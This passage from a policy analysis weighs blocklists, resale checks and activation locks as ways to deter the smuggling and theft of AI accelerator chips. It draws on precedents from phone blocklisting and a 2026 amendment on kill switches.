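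Resale checks on phones are the closest precedent for blocking a listed chip. The GSMA lets traders and recyclers check a phone before they buy it, and India's rules of October 2025 let the government make such checks compulsory for anyone who deals in used phones. If resellers refused listed goods, a chip smuggler might be hurt more than a phone thief, because the thief paid nothing for the phone and still profits at a third of its price. A smuggler who bought a B200 for $30,000 and planned to sell it for $36,000 would lose the whole profit if the selling price fell by one-sixth.

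Whether listing would cause such a fall depends on the buyer. A 2 per cent annual failure rate gives a chip about a 10 per cent chance of needing repair over five years. Losing the manufacturer's repair service would take $3,000 off the chip's value to a company that planned to use it, or only $200 if a workshop could repair it instead. Neither loss is enough to remove the smuggler's profit. Chinese buyers already know that the chips are smuggled, so they would learn nothing new from a listing, and they have few lawful alternatives.

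Insurers and lenders matter mainly to large companies. A lender that accepts accelerators as collateral has its own reason to check that the borrower owns them and can legally sell them. Smugglers with a few servers in a warehouse probably have no loan or insurance policy to lose.

A blocklist would therefore work best against companies that want to do business internationally, and worst against a Chinese laboratory that intends to keep its chips. Revoking a chip's certificate would add little, for the same reason. A blocklist could still make intermediaries more cautious.

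### Listing a chip by mistake

If the custodian listed the 48 packages missing from the consignment plus eight others by clerical error, one listed chip in seven would belong to an honest owner. Most phone networks block only one phone at a time, but accelerators work in groups. If a marketplace refused a server because one of its eight GPUs was wrongly listed, the owner would lose $576 a day in rent. If the refusal interrupted a training run on 1,000 GPUs, the idle machines would cost $3,000 an hour.

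Someone might also make a false listing deliberately, as Apple feared with phones. A company could report a competitor's servers stolen just before a large contract began, which is one reason to accept such reports only from the recorded owner or an inspector. The custodian should also notify the owner of every listing immediately, so that a signed response from the chip can correct a clerical error before it does much harm.

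V100s and A100s can't sign, so the custodian should ask for a photograph of the label and the server's own inventory before listing a chip. Some cases will also need a visit.

Services should also respond in proportion to the evidence. A resale platform can reasonably delay a sale for two days while the custodian checks the chip's entry. A cloud marketplace could stop offering a listed chip to new customers but let current ones finish their work. No company should withhold security fixes, because that would mostly harm tenants who did nothing wrong.

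### Locks inside the chip

Activation Lock worked better than network blocking partly because Apple's servers had to approve the phone before it would work again. An equivalent accelerator would need regular permission from its manufacturer or the custodian to keep working. This would allow blocking of chips in China and chips whose owners never rent them out, but it is close to the kill switch that Nvidia has opposed.

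Under Huizenga's 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act, nothing in the text may be construed to direct the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a set area. The amendment doesn't ban these mechanisms, and it leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers unchanged. The clause would probably cover a driver that wouldn't run on a listed GPU. It would not cover a marketplace's refusal to rent out the GPU, because the chip would still work.

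A milder version would require a chip to get permission only once, on delivery. Dion Price, chief executive of the phone security company Trustonic, told the MPs that his company receives the IMEIs of new phones in bulk and can lock a stolen one within 30 seconds. Its customers in 35 countries use this to protect phones in lorries and shops. Accelerators could similarly leave the factory inactive and start working only after the buyer confirmed their arrival and the custodian checked their location.

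This would protect the 160 boxed spares, which a thief could otherwise sell immediately. It would also have complicated the alleged Supermicro scheme, because the customer in Southeast Asia would have had to unpack thousands of machines, power them up and pass the check before they were usable in China. It wouldn't stop a buyer from activating chips honestly and selling them a year later.

One-time activation also limits the damage when the system fails. If the activation server went down for two days, the cloud company couldn't install new modules. If its 8,000 running chips needed constant permission, the same failure would stop them all and cost about $1.15 million in lost computing time.
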